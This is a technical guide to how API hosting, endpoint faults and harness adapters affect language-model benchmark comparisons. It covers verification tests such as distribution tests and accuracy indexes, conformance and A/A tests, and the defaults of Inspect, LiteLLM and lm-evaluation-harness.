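Evaluators usually test closed models through the developer's API, so no router chooses between hosting companies, but their results still depend on the developer's servers. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and has to keep the results equivalent across them.

In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's replies worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's account, and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident report, gives the dates of the first:

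| Bug | Models | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers configured for a different context length | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September |
| A wrong setting on servers with Google's chips corrupted the output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August |
| The same wrong setting | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler bug affected the step that finds the most probable tokens | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

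The incident report also lists Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 as affected, apparently by the compiler bug. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day, and that bugs alone had caused the problems. Whatever the cause, anyone who compared Sonnet 4 with a rival model in late August may have tested a damaged version of it.

The routing bug was at its worst on 31 August, when it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in one hour. Suppose misrouted requests scored ten points lower. If they were spread evenly, every evaluator testing the model in that hour would have lost 1.6 points. But *Anthropic full postmortem* (Kellogg, 2025) reports that the routing was "sticky", so a session that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. One evaluator could have lost the full ten points while others lost nothing. Repeating the test in the same session wouldn't have revealed the fault,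 because the repeats would have gone to the same server.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, according to the company's account (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many benchmark scores from those weeks may therefore have changed little, but this also makes a steady score weak evidence that a server is working properly. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to the conversations that users were complaining about.

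Other incidents prevented some replies but did not degrade the rest. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) reports that on 12 and 13 January 2026, mismatched server settings sent too much of Claude Opus 4.5's traffic to some of Anthropic's servers, raising error rates for about two hours in total. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change that lowered the API's success rate for about 20 minutes. A harness that records status codes will detect such failures and can rerun the items later. The three bugs of August 2025 were more dangerous for comparisons because the damaged replies looked like ordinary ones.

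A drop in quality can also come from a change to the developer's product. In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping changes to the product, including one to reasoning effort. The weights and the API were unaffected. An evaluator who used Claude Code as the scaffold during those weeks could have recorded a decline that would not have appeared through the API with the same model and a different scaffold.

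## Testing whether an endpoint serves the model it names

An evaluator who doesn't run the server can test it only by sending requests and examining the replies. The evaluator may have to repeat this for many endpoints that offer the same model. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 28 endpoints from 24 providers for the open model GLM-5.3.

The two main kinds of test are capability tests and distribution tests. A capability test runs a benchmark on the endpoint and on a reference deployment (a copy of the model running with known weights and settings) and compares the scores. A distribution test sends the same prompts to both many times and checks whether the replies could come from the same probability distribution. Distribution tests cost little to run and need no answer key, but they also detect differences that have no effect on a benchmark score.

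### Comparing scores with a reference deployment

Scores from several providers show whether the providers differ, but not which score is right. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and providers, therefore runs its own copy of each open model it covers. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched its Endpoint Accuracy Index in August, starting with GLM-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Version 1.1 followed in November. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, it combines three tests, each weighted towards harder questions:

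| Test | What it measures | Questions | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4-500 | Tool calls | 500 | 3 |
| HLE-250 | Expert-level academic questions | 250 | 10 |
| AA-LCR-25 | Reasoning over about 100,000 tokens of documents | 25 | 25 |

If b, h and l are the endpoint's average accuracies on the three tests, and b₀, h₀ and l₀ are the reference's, the index is

(b/b₀ + h/h₀ + l/l₀) / 3

An endpoint that matches the reference scores 100%. Each result has a 95% confidence interval based on how much the endpoint's and the reference's scores vary between runs. If the interval includes 100%, Artificial Analysis describes the endpoint as at parity.

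Version 1.0 ran the long-document test only 10 times; with 25 runs, its interval should be about 40% narrower. Version 1.1 also corrected the answer keys for two of the 25 questions. Answer-key errors matter less here than in an ordinary benchmark, because they lower the endpoint's and the reference's scores by the same amount.

Artificial Analysis uses the temperature that the model's developer recommends, the highest reasoning level, and the longest output and context the endpoint allows. For each reference, it publishes the chips, server software, weights, numerical precision and main launch settings. Readers need these details because the reference can have bugs too. For Muse Spark Open, one of the models added in November, Artificial Analysis had to patch the server's tool-call parser.

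In the August results, the main problem for GLM-5.2 was low output limits, and the most restrictive endpoints got half the reference score or less on HLE-250. The main problem for gpt-oss-120b was tool calls, and some endpoints scored 22% on the tool test, compared with 37% for the reference. Most DeepSeek V4 Pro endpoints performed about as well as the reference. Artificial Analysis also found that the worst endpoints produced about half as many output tokens as the reference, so an unusually low token count is a warning sign that is easy to check.

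The combined index can hide a serious fault. Suppose an endpoint scores 22% on tool calls and the reference scores 37%, so the endpoint reaches 59% of the reference on that test. If it matches the reference on the other two tests, its index is still 86%. Anyone testing agents should check the tool-call score separately.

Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives version 1.1 results for 15 providers, along with the share of requests that failed in its speed tests. Six of them are:

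| Provider | Accuracy compared with the reference | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 104% | 3.4% |
| Crusoe | 100% | 0.0% |
| DeepInfra | 98% | 31.6% |
| Groq | 90% | 4.7% |
| Together AI | 81% | 7.3% |
| Google Vertex | 78% | 0.0% |

Google Vertex had the lowest accuracy of all 15 even though none of its requests failed, while DeepInfra came close to the reference despite failing almost a third of its requests. An evaluator who monitored only error codes would have wrongly preferred Google Vertex to DeepInfra.

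Precision labels are also an unreliable guide. The GLM-5.2 endpoints from DeepInfra and Nebius are both labelled FP4, a 4-bit format, but DeepInfra's scores 73% and Nebius's scores 100% in the version 1.0 results on Artificial Analysis' Japanese-language page, *GLM-5.2 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析*.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Evaluators can also run a capability test themselves and compare the results with scores that the developer publishes. Moonshot AI released the Kimi Vendor Verifier for this purpose in April 2026, together with its model Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks:

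| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the endpoint enforces the required temperature, top-p and other settings |
| OCRBench | Image handling, in a quick five-minute test |
| MMMU Pro | Preparation of many kinds of images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Long replies to contest mathematics problems |
| K2VV ToolCall | When the model calls tools, and whether the inputs are valid |
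| SWE-bench | Work on real software as an agent |

An endpoint has to pass the settings check before the benchmarks begin. Otherwise, an endpoint that ignores the requested temperature could look as if it had damaged weights. Moonshot AI investigated complaints about odd scores for an earlier model, K2 Thinking, and found that wrong sampling settings caused many of them. When the model is thinking, Moonshot's own API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 0.95.

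The mathematics test is meant to catch cache faults and quantization losses that may appear only in long replies. Moonshot AI's own API scores 98.4% on it, averaged over 32 attempts with up to 98,304 tokens each.

A complete run of the verifier took Moonshot AI about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, and the SWE-bench check isn't public. Moonshot AI also sells access to the API used as the standard, so it is judging its competitors, though anyone can repeat the public checks.

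### Comparing the text itself

Distribution tests need many replies because a single reply is weak evidence of which model produced it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several APIs and to their own copies of two models, always taking the most probable token. The replies never matched exactly. Asking a model to identify itself didn't work well either, because models usually gave only their family and developer, and a system prompt could make them give a different name.

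Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short extract from Wikipedia.
2. The reference and the endpoint each write 250 continuations of up to 50 tokens, an average of ten per prompt.
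3. The evaluator takes pairs of continuations of the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token.
4. The average count is A_rr for two continuations from the reference, A_ee for two from the endpoint, and A_re for one from each. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = A_rr + A_ee − 2 · A_re

5. The evaluator shuffles the 500 continuations into two random groups many times and recalculates the statistic. If random groups rarely give a value as large as the original one, the endpoint fails.

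If two continuations from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, for each source, and two from different sources agree at 9, the MMD is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both sources have the same distribution, all three averages should be about equal and the MMD close to zero. Gao and colleagues scale the counts, so their published values are much smaller.

In simulations, this test had a median power of 77.4% against models altered by quantization or by watermarking, which puts a hidden statistical pattern in the text. This means it detected a typical altered copy about three-quarters of the time. It always detected replacement by an unrelated model, but caught about 75% of replacements between some closely related Llama models.

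Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine providers in summer 2024, at less than a dollar per test. Eleven endpoints produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Every Perplexity endpoint failed. Perplexity's continuations of one prompt were suspiciously similar, with several naming the same publisher and year, but a sampling setting could explain this as easily as altered weights. Together AI's endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, and states that no provider saw the research before publication.

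A large MMD doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the MMD and the difference in accuracy (R² = 0.39). Two endpoints can both fail a problem with different code, which raises the MMD but leaves their scores equal.

### Average and occasional faults

A provider may also serve a model correctly most of the time but occasionally serve it badly, for example because one server in a group has the wrong settings. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent (2026) designed a two-part test for this. They compared DeepSeek's official API for V4 Flash with six other routes to the model, some of which belong to Tencent's cloud computing competitors.

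The first part measures the average difference. Each of 12 prompts asks the model to choose a digit, sometimes with stated odds, and the endpoint answers each prompt 50 times with a single token. The reference has to answer each prompt only once, because it also returns the probability of each token. If π_i is the reference's probability for digit i, and θ_i is the endpoint's, the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

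D = Σ θ_i · ln(θ_i / π_i)

D is zero if the probabilities are the same. If the reference chooses each of two digits half the time and the endpoint chooses the first one 80% of the time, D is about 0.19. Wu and colleagues estimate D from the 50 answers. Even an endpoint with the same probabilities as the reference would rarely match them exactly in so few answers, so they subtract the average estimate from 20,000 simulations of such an endpoint.

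The second part checks for occasional faults. The endpoint generates 500 tokens, and the reference then computes the probability p of each one. A token's surprise is −ln p, so improbable tokens have high surprise. Wu and colleagues subtract the expected surprise, calculated from the reference's own probabilities, from each token's surprise. They average the differences over the 500 tokens and take the absolute value. They repeat this 20 times and report the full range, so one bad run remains visible.

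The table shows both parts, together with each route's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1:

| Route | Average divergence | Typical long run (median) | Worst long run | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official API | −0.001 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 53.9% |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | 0.008 | 0.029 | 50.6% |
| Ark | 0.159 | 0.007 | 0.029 | 59.6% |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 0.006 | 0.020 | 42.7% |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 0.004 | 0.050 | 58.4% |
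| DeepInfra | 0.119 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 51.7% |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 0.009 | 0.060 | 37.1% |

All six third-party routes failed the first part, and the official API passed. The second part is useful for routes like StreamLake, whose typical run was closer to the reference than the official API's but whose worst run was the second worst in the study. Twenty runs are too few to estimate how often such a bad run occurs.

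The second part also misses some differences between the endpoint and the reference. If the reference gives two words a probability of 50% each, both have exactly the expected surprise, so an endpoint that always chose the first word would get a perfect result.

### What a pass or a fail shows

Failing Ventor-QTest was a poor predictor of how well a route answered hard questions. The seven routes scored between 69.7% and 74.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a difference of ten questions out of 198, which chance could easily produce among equally good endpoints. Aliyun had by far the largest average divergence, yet it solved only three fewer Terminal-Bench tasks than the official API.

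Wu and colleagues suggest that occasional faults may matter more in long agent tasks, because each additional request is another chance to meet one. They sorted the Terminal-Bench tasks by how many requests other routes had needed and looked at DigitalOcean, which had the worst long runs:

| Tasks, by number of requests | DigitalOcean | Average of five other routes | DigitalOcean's timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
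| Fewest | 82.6% | 76.5% | 4 |
| Second quarter | 31.8% | 62.7% | 10 |
| Third quarter | 18.2% | 37.3% | 16 |
| Most | 13.6% | 28.2% | 17 |

DigitalOcean did worse on longer tasks, but so did the other routes, and its deficit was largest in the second quarter, not the last. Timeouts account for 47 of its 56 failures, so a slow server could explain most of the result without any change in the text. StreamLake also counts against the theory, since its long runs were almost as bad but it had the second-best Terminal-Bench score. Wu and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and they didn't run the benchmark at the same time as the other tests.

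A failed distribution test also doesn't identify the cause. Wu and colleagues' records don't include top-p, so different default settings might explain some of the failures. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only a model's settings or system prompt. DeepSeek Flash failed their distribution test at least 99% of the time after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in JSON. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was less sensitive and passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes.

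With enough samples, a distribution test would detect even harmless rounding differences between deployments of the same model, and almost every endpoint would fail. Evaluators therefore need to measure the size of a difference as well as its statistical significance. For scale, Gao and colleagues found that Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

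Passing a test is weak evidence if the test could easily have missed a fault. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the MMD test detected 8-bit copies of smaller models less than 20% of the time, well below the 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported for a wider range of changes. An endpoint can also be "at parity" on the Endpoint Accuracy Index only because its confidence interval is wide, such as 88% to 102%.

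Testing many endpoints creates the opposite risk, that a perfect endpoint will fail by chance. If 15 perfect endpoints each have a 5% chance of falling outside the range, and the results are independent, there is a 54% chance that at least one will. Wu and colleagues adjusted their significance tests for the number of routes, and anyone who tests a long list of providers should do the same.

The most informative check for a benchmark comparison is a capability test that resembles the benchmark, with similar reply lengths and the same use of tools. A distribution test is better as an early warning. If an endpoint fails a distribution test, the evaluator should check the endpoint's settings and run a capability test before deciding that it serves the wrong model.

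### Providers that hide a substitution

A dishonest provider can make a cheaper model harder to detect by using it for only some requests. If it sends a random share q of requests to the substitute, the MMD shrinks to

q² · MMD₁

where MMD₁ is the value when the substitute answers everything. With q = 20%, only 4% of the original signal remains. When Cai and colleagues mixed in 20% of replies from an 8-bit copy, the test raised the alarm about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. A capability test loses less of its signal. If the substitute is ten points worse, using it for 20% of requests lowers the expected score by two points, though detecting a two-point drop takes many questions.

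A provider can also recognise the test. Model Equality Testing, Ventor-QTest and the Kimi Vendor Verifier are public, so a provider could keep a list of their prompts and send those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Keeping the prompts secret helps only until the provider has received them a few times. Wu and colleagues add a fresh random code to each of their long prompts, which stops the provider from preparing answers in advance. But a provider could still recognise the type of prompt, since few ordinary customers repeatedly ask a model to choose a digit. Both Wu and colleagues and Cai and colleagues describe this attack as possible but did not observe it.

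The best defence is to use prompts that look like normal traffic. Gao and colleagues' method works with any prompts, so a company can test an endpoint on requests from its own application. This is harder for evaluators who use public benchmarks, because a provider can recognise those questions too. If it sends only those questions to the genuine model, the score is accurate for the model's weights but not for the service customers receive, and the evaluator can't discover this from the benchmark alone.

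### Testing closed models

Nobody outside the developer can set up a reference deployment of a closed model, but if the evaluator reaches the model through a reseller, the developer's own API can serve as the reference. Miao and colleagues designed their test for this case. It uses five prompts that ask the model to choose from a short list of, for example, letters, numbers or colours. The evaluator collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from the official API once, and later compares them with 50 answers per prompt from the reseller.

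They tried the test on 16 models, including versions of Claude and GPT, by substituting each one for each of the others. The average p-value was below 0.005 in all 240 combinations, compared with around 0.5 to 0.6 when the model was genuine. For the four models whose costs they calculated, one test of a reseller cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

Miao and colleagues can also estimate which model a reseller is using and for what share of requests. In simulations where half the requests went to a substitute, the estimated share was typically off by about six percentage points. The method assumes that the share is the same for all prompts and that the substitute is one of the models already on file.

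Some tests can't be run without probabilities from the reference. Both parts of Ventor-QTest, for example, require them. Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025, OpenAI's API returned probabilities for the top 20 tokens, while Anthropic's returned none.

An evaluator who uses the developer's own API has nothing independent to compare it with. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing the API's replies over time instead. An evaluator can send a fixed set of prompts before, during and after a benchmark run and test whether the replies have changed. The prompts are best spread over several sessions, because a fault such as Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025 may affect some sessions and not others. A change would show that earlier and later scores may not be comparable, but not which version was the right one. The test would also miss a fault that was there from the start.

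Proof would require the provider's cooperation. Cai and colleagues discuss trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can certify which code and weights are running. On one chip with a small Llama model, using one lowered the server's output by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request. Customers would have to trust the chip's maker, and the developer would have to publish a digital fingerprint of the weights for them to check. Even a certified server can have bugs. The vLLM server that built Kimi K2's prompts incorrectly was running the genuine weights.

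## Standardising adapters and test runs

Evaluators control their own adapters and how they run tests, even though they can't fix a provider's servers. Many of the errors described so far arise because a harness treats two providers differently and doesn't record the difference. A contract that every adapter must meet, some simple tests and a fixed procedure for each run prevent many of these errors.

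### An adapter contract

An adapter contract specifies what every adapter in a harness must accept, return and reject. The harness builds one canonical request, in a single standard format, and gets back one canonical response, whichever provider it is using. In pseudocode, the contract could look like this:

```
Request:
    model, messages, tools, tool_choice
    temperature, top_p, effort, output_limit
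        # each is a value or PROVIDER_DEFAULT, never blank

Response:
    text, reasoning, tool_calls
    finish_reason    # complete, tool_call, length, refusal, none
    usage            # input, cached, reasoning and visible tokens
    served_model, provider
    error_class      # none, rate_limit, quota, server,
                     # network, timeout, bad_request
    attempts         # time, status code, request ID and wait for each
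    raw              # the provider's reply, unchanged

call(request, endpoint):
    for each setting that is not PROVIDER_DEFAULT:
        if the endpoint does not support its value:
            raise UnsupportedSetting
    repeat up to MAX_ATTEMPTS times:
        reply = endpoint.send(request)
        add the details to attempts
        if the reply arrived in full:
            if served_model differs from request.model:
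                raise WrongModel
            return Response(reply, attempts)
        if error_class is quota or bad_request: stop
        wait, longer each time
    return Response(no text, last error_class, attempts)
```

The first check in `call` matters most. Anthropic's API, for example, has rejected temperature, top-p and top-k settings since the version dated 21 October 2026. According to UK AISI's *Model Providers*, Inspect leaves these settings out of its requests to Claude and logs a warning. Under the contract, `call` would stop a request for temperature 0 before it reached Claude. The evaluator would then have to enter the provider's default for Claude in the configuration, so readers could see that the models ran at different temperatures.

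The drawback is that a comparison of ten models may stop several times at the start. Dealing with this takes the evaluator a few minutes, whereas a warning is easy to miss among thousands of log lines. Artificial Analysis is more lenient when it tests providers. If an endpoint doesn't support the standard tool-choice setting, Artificial Analysis uses the closest supported one. This is reasonable for testing endpoints, but in a comparison of models it adds a difference in settings between them.

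LiteLLM also raises an error by default, but the error message includes an instruction to get around it by setting `drop_params` to true. A bug report for Drupal, software for building websites, quotes the message, which appeared when a chat tool sent two unsupported settings to Claude on Amazon Bedrock. An evaluator in a hurry may well follow the instruction, and LiteLLM will then silently drop every other unsupported setting too. The `additional_drop_params` option is safer because it removes only the settings that the evaluator lists.

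No adapter can catch every ignored setting this way. LiteLLM checks only settings from OpenAI's format and passes any others straight to the provider, which may accept them without applying them.

The response format matters because an adapter can easily discard information the evaluator needs later. The open research group EleutherAI maintains lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used harness for open models. Its *API Model Backend* includes a short example of a custom adapter. The example sends only the model's name, the prompt, an output limit and a temperature. It receives a random seed from the harness but doesn't pass it on, and it keeps only the text of each reply. Anyone who copies the example therefore loses the finish reason, which shows whether a reply was truncated.

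### Conformance tests

A conformance test checks whether an adapter meets the contract. Some of these tests need the real endpoint, but many can use a mock server, a small program on the evaluator's own computer that returns prepared responses. A mock server costs nothing to run and can produce faults on demand, such as a connection that breaks after exactly 20 tokens.

| Test | Expected result |
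|---|---|
| The mock server returns 429 twice with a required wait of two seconds, then answers | One complete reply and three logged attempts, at least two seconds apart |
| The mock server returns 429 because the account has no credit | One attempt, with the error class "quota" |
| The mock server sends the success code and 20 tokens, then closes the connection | A network error and a retry; the harness doesn't score the fragment |
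| The mock server sends the success code and an empty body | A server error and a retry |
| The request contains a temperature that the model doesn't accept | An error before the adapter sends anything |
| The real model has to count to 1,000 within 200 tokens | The finish reason "length" and about 200 output tokens |
| The real model has to write a very long list, with the highest output limit | The finish reason "complete" |
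| The real model answers 20 hard questions at its lowest and highest reasoning effort | Clearly more reasoning tokens at the highest effort |
| One tool returns a random code that a second tool needs as its input | Two valid tool calls, and later requests that include the earlier reasoning or its ID |
| The answer extractor reads "C" in plain text, in bold, in `\boxed{}` and after a rejected "B" | C each time |
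| The answer extractor reads a reply that contains no answer | A parse failure |

An adapter that fails on the mock server is faulty, but if it fails only on the real endpoint, the evaluator should suspect the endpoint first. The effort test uses the lowest and highest levels because neighbouring levels may have the same effect at some providers. This test would have caught the fault that Epoch AI found with gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock.

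Evaluators should repeat the tests whenever they update the harness, because even well-maintained adapters have such faults. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists several that Inspect's developers fixed in October. One, which the broken-connection test is meant to detect, could pass a provider's mid-stream error to an agent as a malformed success. Another cut off long replies from Gemini at an output cap.

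### The A/A test

Conformance tests find only the faults that someone has thought of. An A/A test, which compares a thing with itself, can find others. The evaluator runs one model at one endpoint through two adapters, such as the harness's own and a short script that uses the provider's library. The model and server are the same, so the adapters must have caused any gap larger than noise.

Suppose an evaluator tests Claude through Inspect and through a script that uses LiteLLM, without setting an output limit in either. LiteLLM's default limit for Claude is 4,096 tokens, according to UK AISI's documentation, while Inspect requests at least 32,000. If hard questions need more than 4,096 tokens, the script will produce a lower score, and without an A/A test the evaluator could easily attribute the difference to the model.

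Before comparing scores, the evaluator can point both adapters at the mock server and compare the requests they send. This takes seconds and would reveal the missing output limit. The benchmark is still necessary because it also tests how the adapters read the replies.

The same questions go through both adapters, so the choice of questions adds no noise, and only the model's varying answers do. Let p be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, and v the average of p(1 − p) over all the questions. With N questions and k runs through each adapter, the standard error of the gap is

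√(2v / (k · N))

For example, take 200 questions and v = 0.1. With one run through each adapter, the standard error is 3.2 points, so two perfect adapters could differ by six points by chance. With eight runs each, the standard error falls to 1.1 points, and 95% of gaps between perfect adapters will be smaller than about 2.2 points.

As with resource limits, the evaluator should choose a tolerance in advance, such as three points, and pass the adapter only if the whole confidence interval lies between −3 and 3. With eight runs each and an observed gap of 0.5 points, the interval runs from about −1.7 to 2.7, so the adapter passes. It also helps to break one adapter on purpose, for instance by removing the reasoning-effort setting, and confirm that it fails the test.

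An adapter that passes the test with one provider may still fail with another, because each provider needs its own translation code. Two adapters can also share a fault if they use the same client library. If one adapter uses Chat Completions and the other uses the Responses API, a gap between their results may be a real effect of the interface rather than a bug.

The test is also useful when an evaluator runs open models on different software. The *lm eval harness guide* warns that results from vLLM may differ slightly from those of Hugging Face's library, and points to a script in lm-evaluation-harness, `model_comparator.py`, for tracing the differences.

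### Running the comparison

Once the adapters pass, the run itself can follow a fixed protocol:

1. Fix the versions of the benchmark, harness, adapters and models.
2. Pin one endpoint for each model and turn off all fallbacks.
3. Limit the number of simultaneous requests separately for each provider.
4. Send the same questions to all backends over the same period.
5. Retry transport failures, such as dropped connections and 429s, but never retry a reply because of its content.
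6. Rerun the errored items until none remain.

A model's short name is often an alias that may refer to different versions over time. UK AISI's *Caching* gives `gpt-5.5` as an example and recommends dated names such as `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`. The harness needs a fixed version too. Inspect had 11 releases between 6 and 31 October 2026, so an evaluator who installs the latest release before testing each model could test every model with a different version of the harness.

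**Pinning.** OpenRouter no longer chooses providers mainly by price. By default, it now weighs measured cost, speed, errors and the quality of tool calls, and the providers' shares can change within minutes. Naming a provider isn't always enough to prevent this, because one provider may have several endpoints for a model. The name `deepinfra`, for example, covers both DeepInfra's fp8 endpoint and its faster "turbo" endpoint for Gemma 4 31B. A fully pinned request includes the exact endpoint:

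```
"provider": {
    "order": ["deepinfra/fp8"],
    "allow_fallbacks": false,
    "require_parameters": true
}
```

Without `allow_fallbacks: false`, `order` only sets a preference, and OpenRouter tries other providers if the first one fails. If evaluators leave the choice of provider open, raising the output limit between two runs can also change which provider is used, because OpenRouter uses only providers that support a reply of the requested length.

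Evaluators should also turn off fallbacks between models. Inspect can have Anthropic's servers pass a refused request to another Claude model. It does this only if the user sets `fallback_models`, but a configuration file copied from another project might include that setting.

**Throttling.** A fixed limit on simultaneous requests is hard to choose because the right number depends on the provider, the account and the time of day. Inspect adjusts the limit for each model automatically, as UK AISI's *Model Concurrency* explains. It starts at 20 simultaneous requests and raises the limit to a default maximum of 100. After a 429 (rate-limit) error, it cuts the limit by a fifth and waits at least 15 seconds before cutting it again. Server errors stop the limit from growing but don't reduce it, since sending fewer requests doesn't help with an outage. An NVIDIA team that generates training data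 replaced LiteLLM with its own code, and NVIDIA's *Owning the Model Stack* names this kind of automatic adjustment as the biggest opportunity.

If throttling makes an agent wait more than five minutes between requests, Anthropic's standard prompt cache expires, and the evaluator pays again to process the whole conversation. The throttled model would then look more expensive in a cost comparison.

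A busy harness can also cause connection errors. Most client libraries time out if a connection takes more than five seconds. If the harness spends longer than that on a calculation, the attempt can time out even though the computer has already made the connection. Inspect therefore allows 60 seconds for most providers.

To interleave backends, the harness can shuffle the questions once, divide them into blocks of perhaps 50, and finish each block on every backend before starting the next. All the models then answer the same questions at nearly the same time, so an hour of network trouble on the evaluator's side affects them all. The comparison runs only as fast as its slowest provider, but the delay matters little for a test that takes a few hours. If single tasks take many hours, the evaluator can use smaller blocks.

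**Retries.** Only one layer of software should retry. If the harness does it, the evaluator should set the client library's retries to zero so that the log contains every attempt. A complete log also helps track costs. Triton AI, a service at the University of California, San Diego, warns that a retry can create a second response and a second charge, since the server may have finished a reply that never reached the user.

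Some adapters automatically retry when a model's output is invalid. When a Gemini model writes a malformed tool call, Inspect retries up to three times, with a correction added to the conversation. This is helpful in an application, but in a comparison it gives Gemini extra chances to write a valid call. The evaluator should either give every model the same chances or turn the feature off.

Retrying whole samples carries a similar risk. Inspect's `retry_on_error` option restarts a sample after any error, including a bug in the agent that only some inputs trigger. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that those inputs may then have a higher chance of success, and advises evaluators to check whether results from retried samples differ significantly from the rest. If the adapter records error classes, the harness can be set to retry a sample only after a transport failure.

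**Rerunning errors.** Inspect's `eval-retry` command keeps the completed samples and reruns only the failed ones, using the endpoint and settings recorded in the log. `eval-set` retries a set of tasks up to ten times by default, according to UK AISI's *inspect eval-set*. When Artificial Analysis has several runs of a test from the same day, it uses the one with the fewest errors. That is much better than picking the run with the best score, though rerunning only the failed items would be cheaper.

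Sometimes a few items never finish. OpenAI, for example, ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble. An agent task can also hang, bring down the whole run and hang again on every retry. Evaluators should decide before the run how many attempts to allow, because otherwise they may be tempted to keep retrying until the score looks right.

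### How three frameworks behave

Inspect and lm-evaluation-harness are complete harnesses, while LiteLLM is an adapter that other programs use. Their defaults differ on most points in the protocol.

| | Inspect | LiteLLM | lm-evaluation-harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retries | Unlimited by default, with waits that grow from 3 seconds to 30 minutes | Optional | Up to the number in `max_retries` |
| Unsupported settings | Depends on the provider; often dropped or lowered with a warning | An error by default; dropped if `drop_params` is true | Depends on the adapter |
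| Saved replies (cache) | Off by default; kept for a week if on | Optional | Off by default; kept in a database file if on |
| Errored items | Stop the run by default; the user can exclude, score or rerun them | Left to the program that uses LiteLLM | No setting in the main function for tolerating or excluding them |

Inspect's default for errored items is the safest, because a run can't end with a normal-looking score while items are missing. Users can relax it, for example with `fail_on_error=0.1`, which tolerates errors in up to 10% of samples and leaves those samples out of the score. This inflates the score if the errors fall on hard items. Another option, `score_on_error`, grades whatever the agent had done before the error. This suits a test in which crashing counts as failing, but it would also count a provider's outage against the model.

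When a model refuses, Inspect by default scores the sample as it stands instead of treating the refusal as an error. An evaluator who wants to separate refusals from wrong answers can set `fail_on_refusal`.

In lm-evaluation-harness, an evaluator has to do more by hand. The harness's *Entry Points* describes a `samples` setting that restricts a run to listed items, so the evaluator can list the failed items, rerun them and merge the results. Turning on the cache should also help, since a second run can reuse saved replies. The harness saves every output by default, and adds its code version and details of the computer to the results.

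The harness also doesn't support its ordinary multiple-choice tasks, such as MMLU, on chat endpoints. These tasks compare the probabilities of the options and run only on endpoints that complete raw text. An evaluator may therefore score an open model by probabilities and a closed chat model by its written answers. The MMLU results of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues show that these two scores aren't comparable.

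Inspect can hide a similar mismatch when it lowers settings. If the evaluator requests the effort level "max" from every model, Inspect lowers it to "high" for Gemini models. If a model reached through a LiteLLM proxy rejects the requested effort, Inspect falls back to the nearest level that works, warns once and uses that level from then on. This keeps the run going, but the evaluator has to look up which level each model used.

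Caching saves money when an evaluator regrades the same replies with new scoring code, but it can also corrupt a comparison. Inspect reuses a saved reply if the model name, web address, messages, generation settings, tools and epoch number all match. An epoch is one pass through the benchmark, so repeated passes normally get fresh replies. If the user sets `per_epoch` to false, every pass gets the same replies, which hides the variation between runs.

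The choice of OpenRouter provider isn't on that list, so an evaluator who tests one provider with the cache on and then switches to another may get the first provider's replies again. The simplest precaution is to clear the cache before every change of backend and leave it off for A/A tests. In lm-evaluation-harness, using a separate cache file for each backend serves the same purpose.

### One common interface or each provider's own

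Evaluators disagree about whether to reach every model through one common interface or through each provider's native one. Supporters of a common interface argue that it is simpler and easier to check. One translation serves many models, other researchers can reproduce the run, and the evaluator can't favour a model by spending more time on its adapter. Epoch AI warns that customising a harness for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark.

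But a common interface can understate what a model can do, as Epoch AI also notes. It recommends using the right software for each provider, citing the gains that OpenAI and MiniMax reported from interfaces that preserve reasoning.

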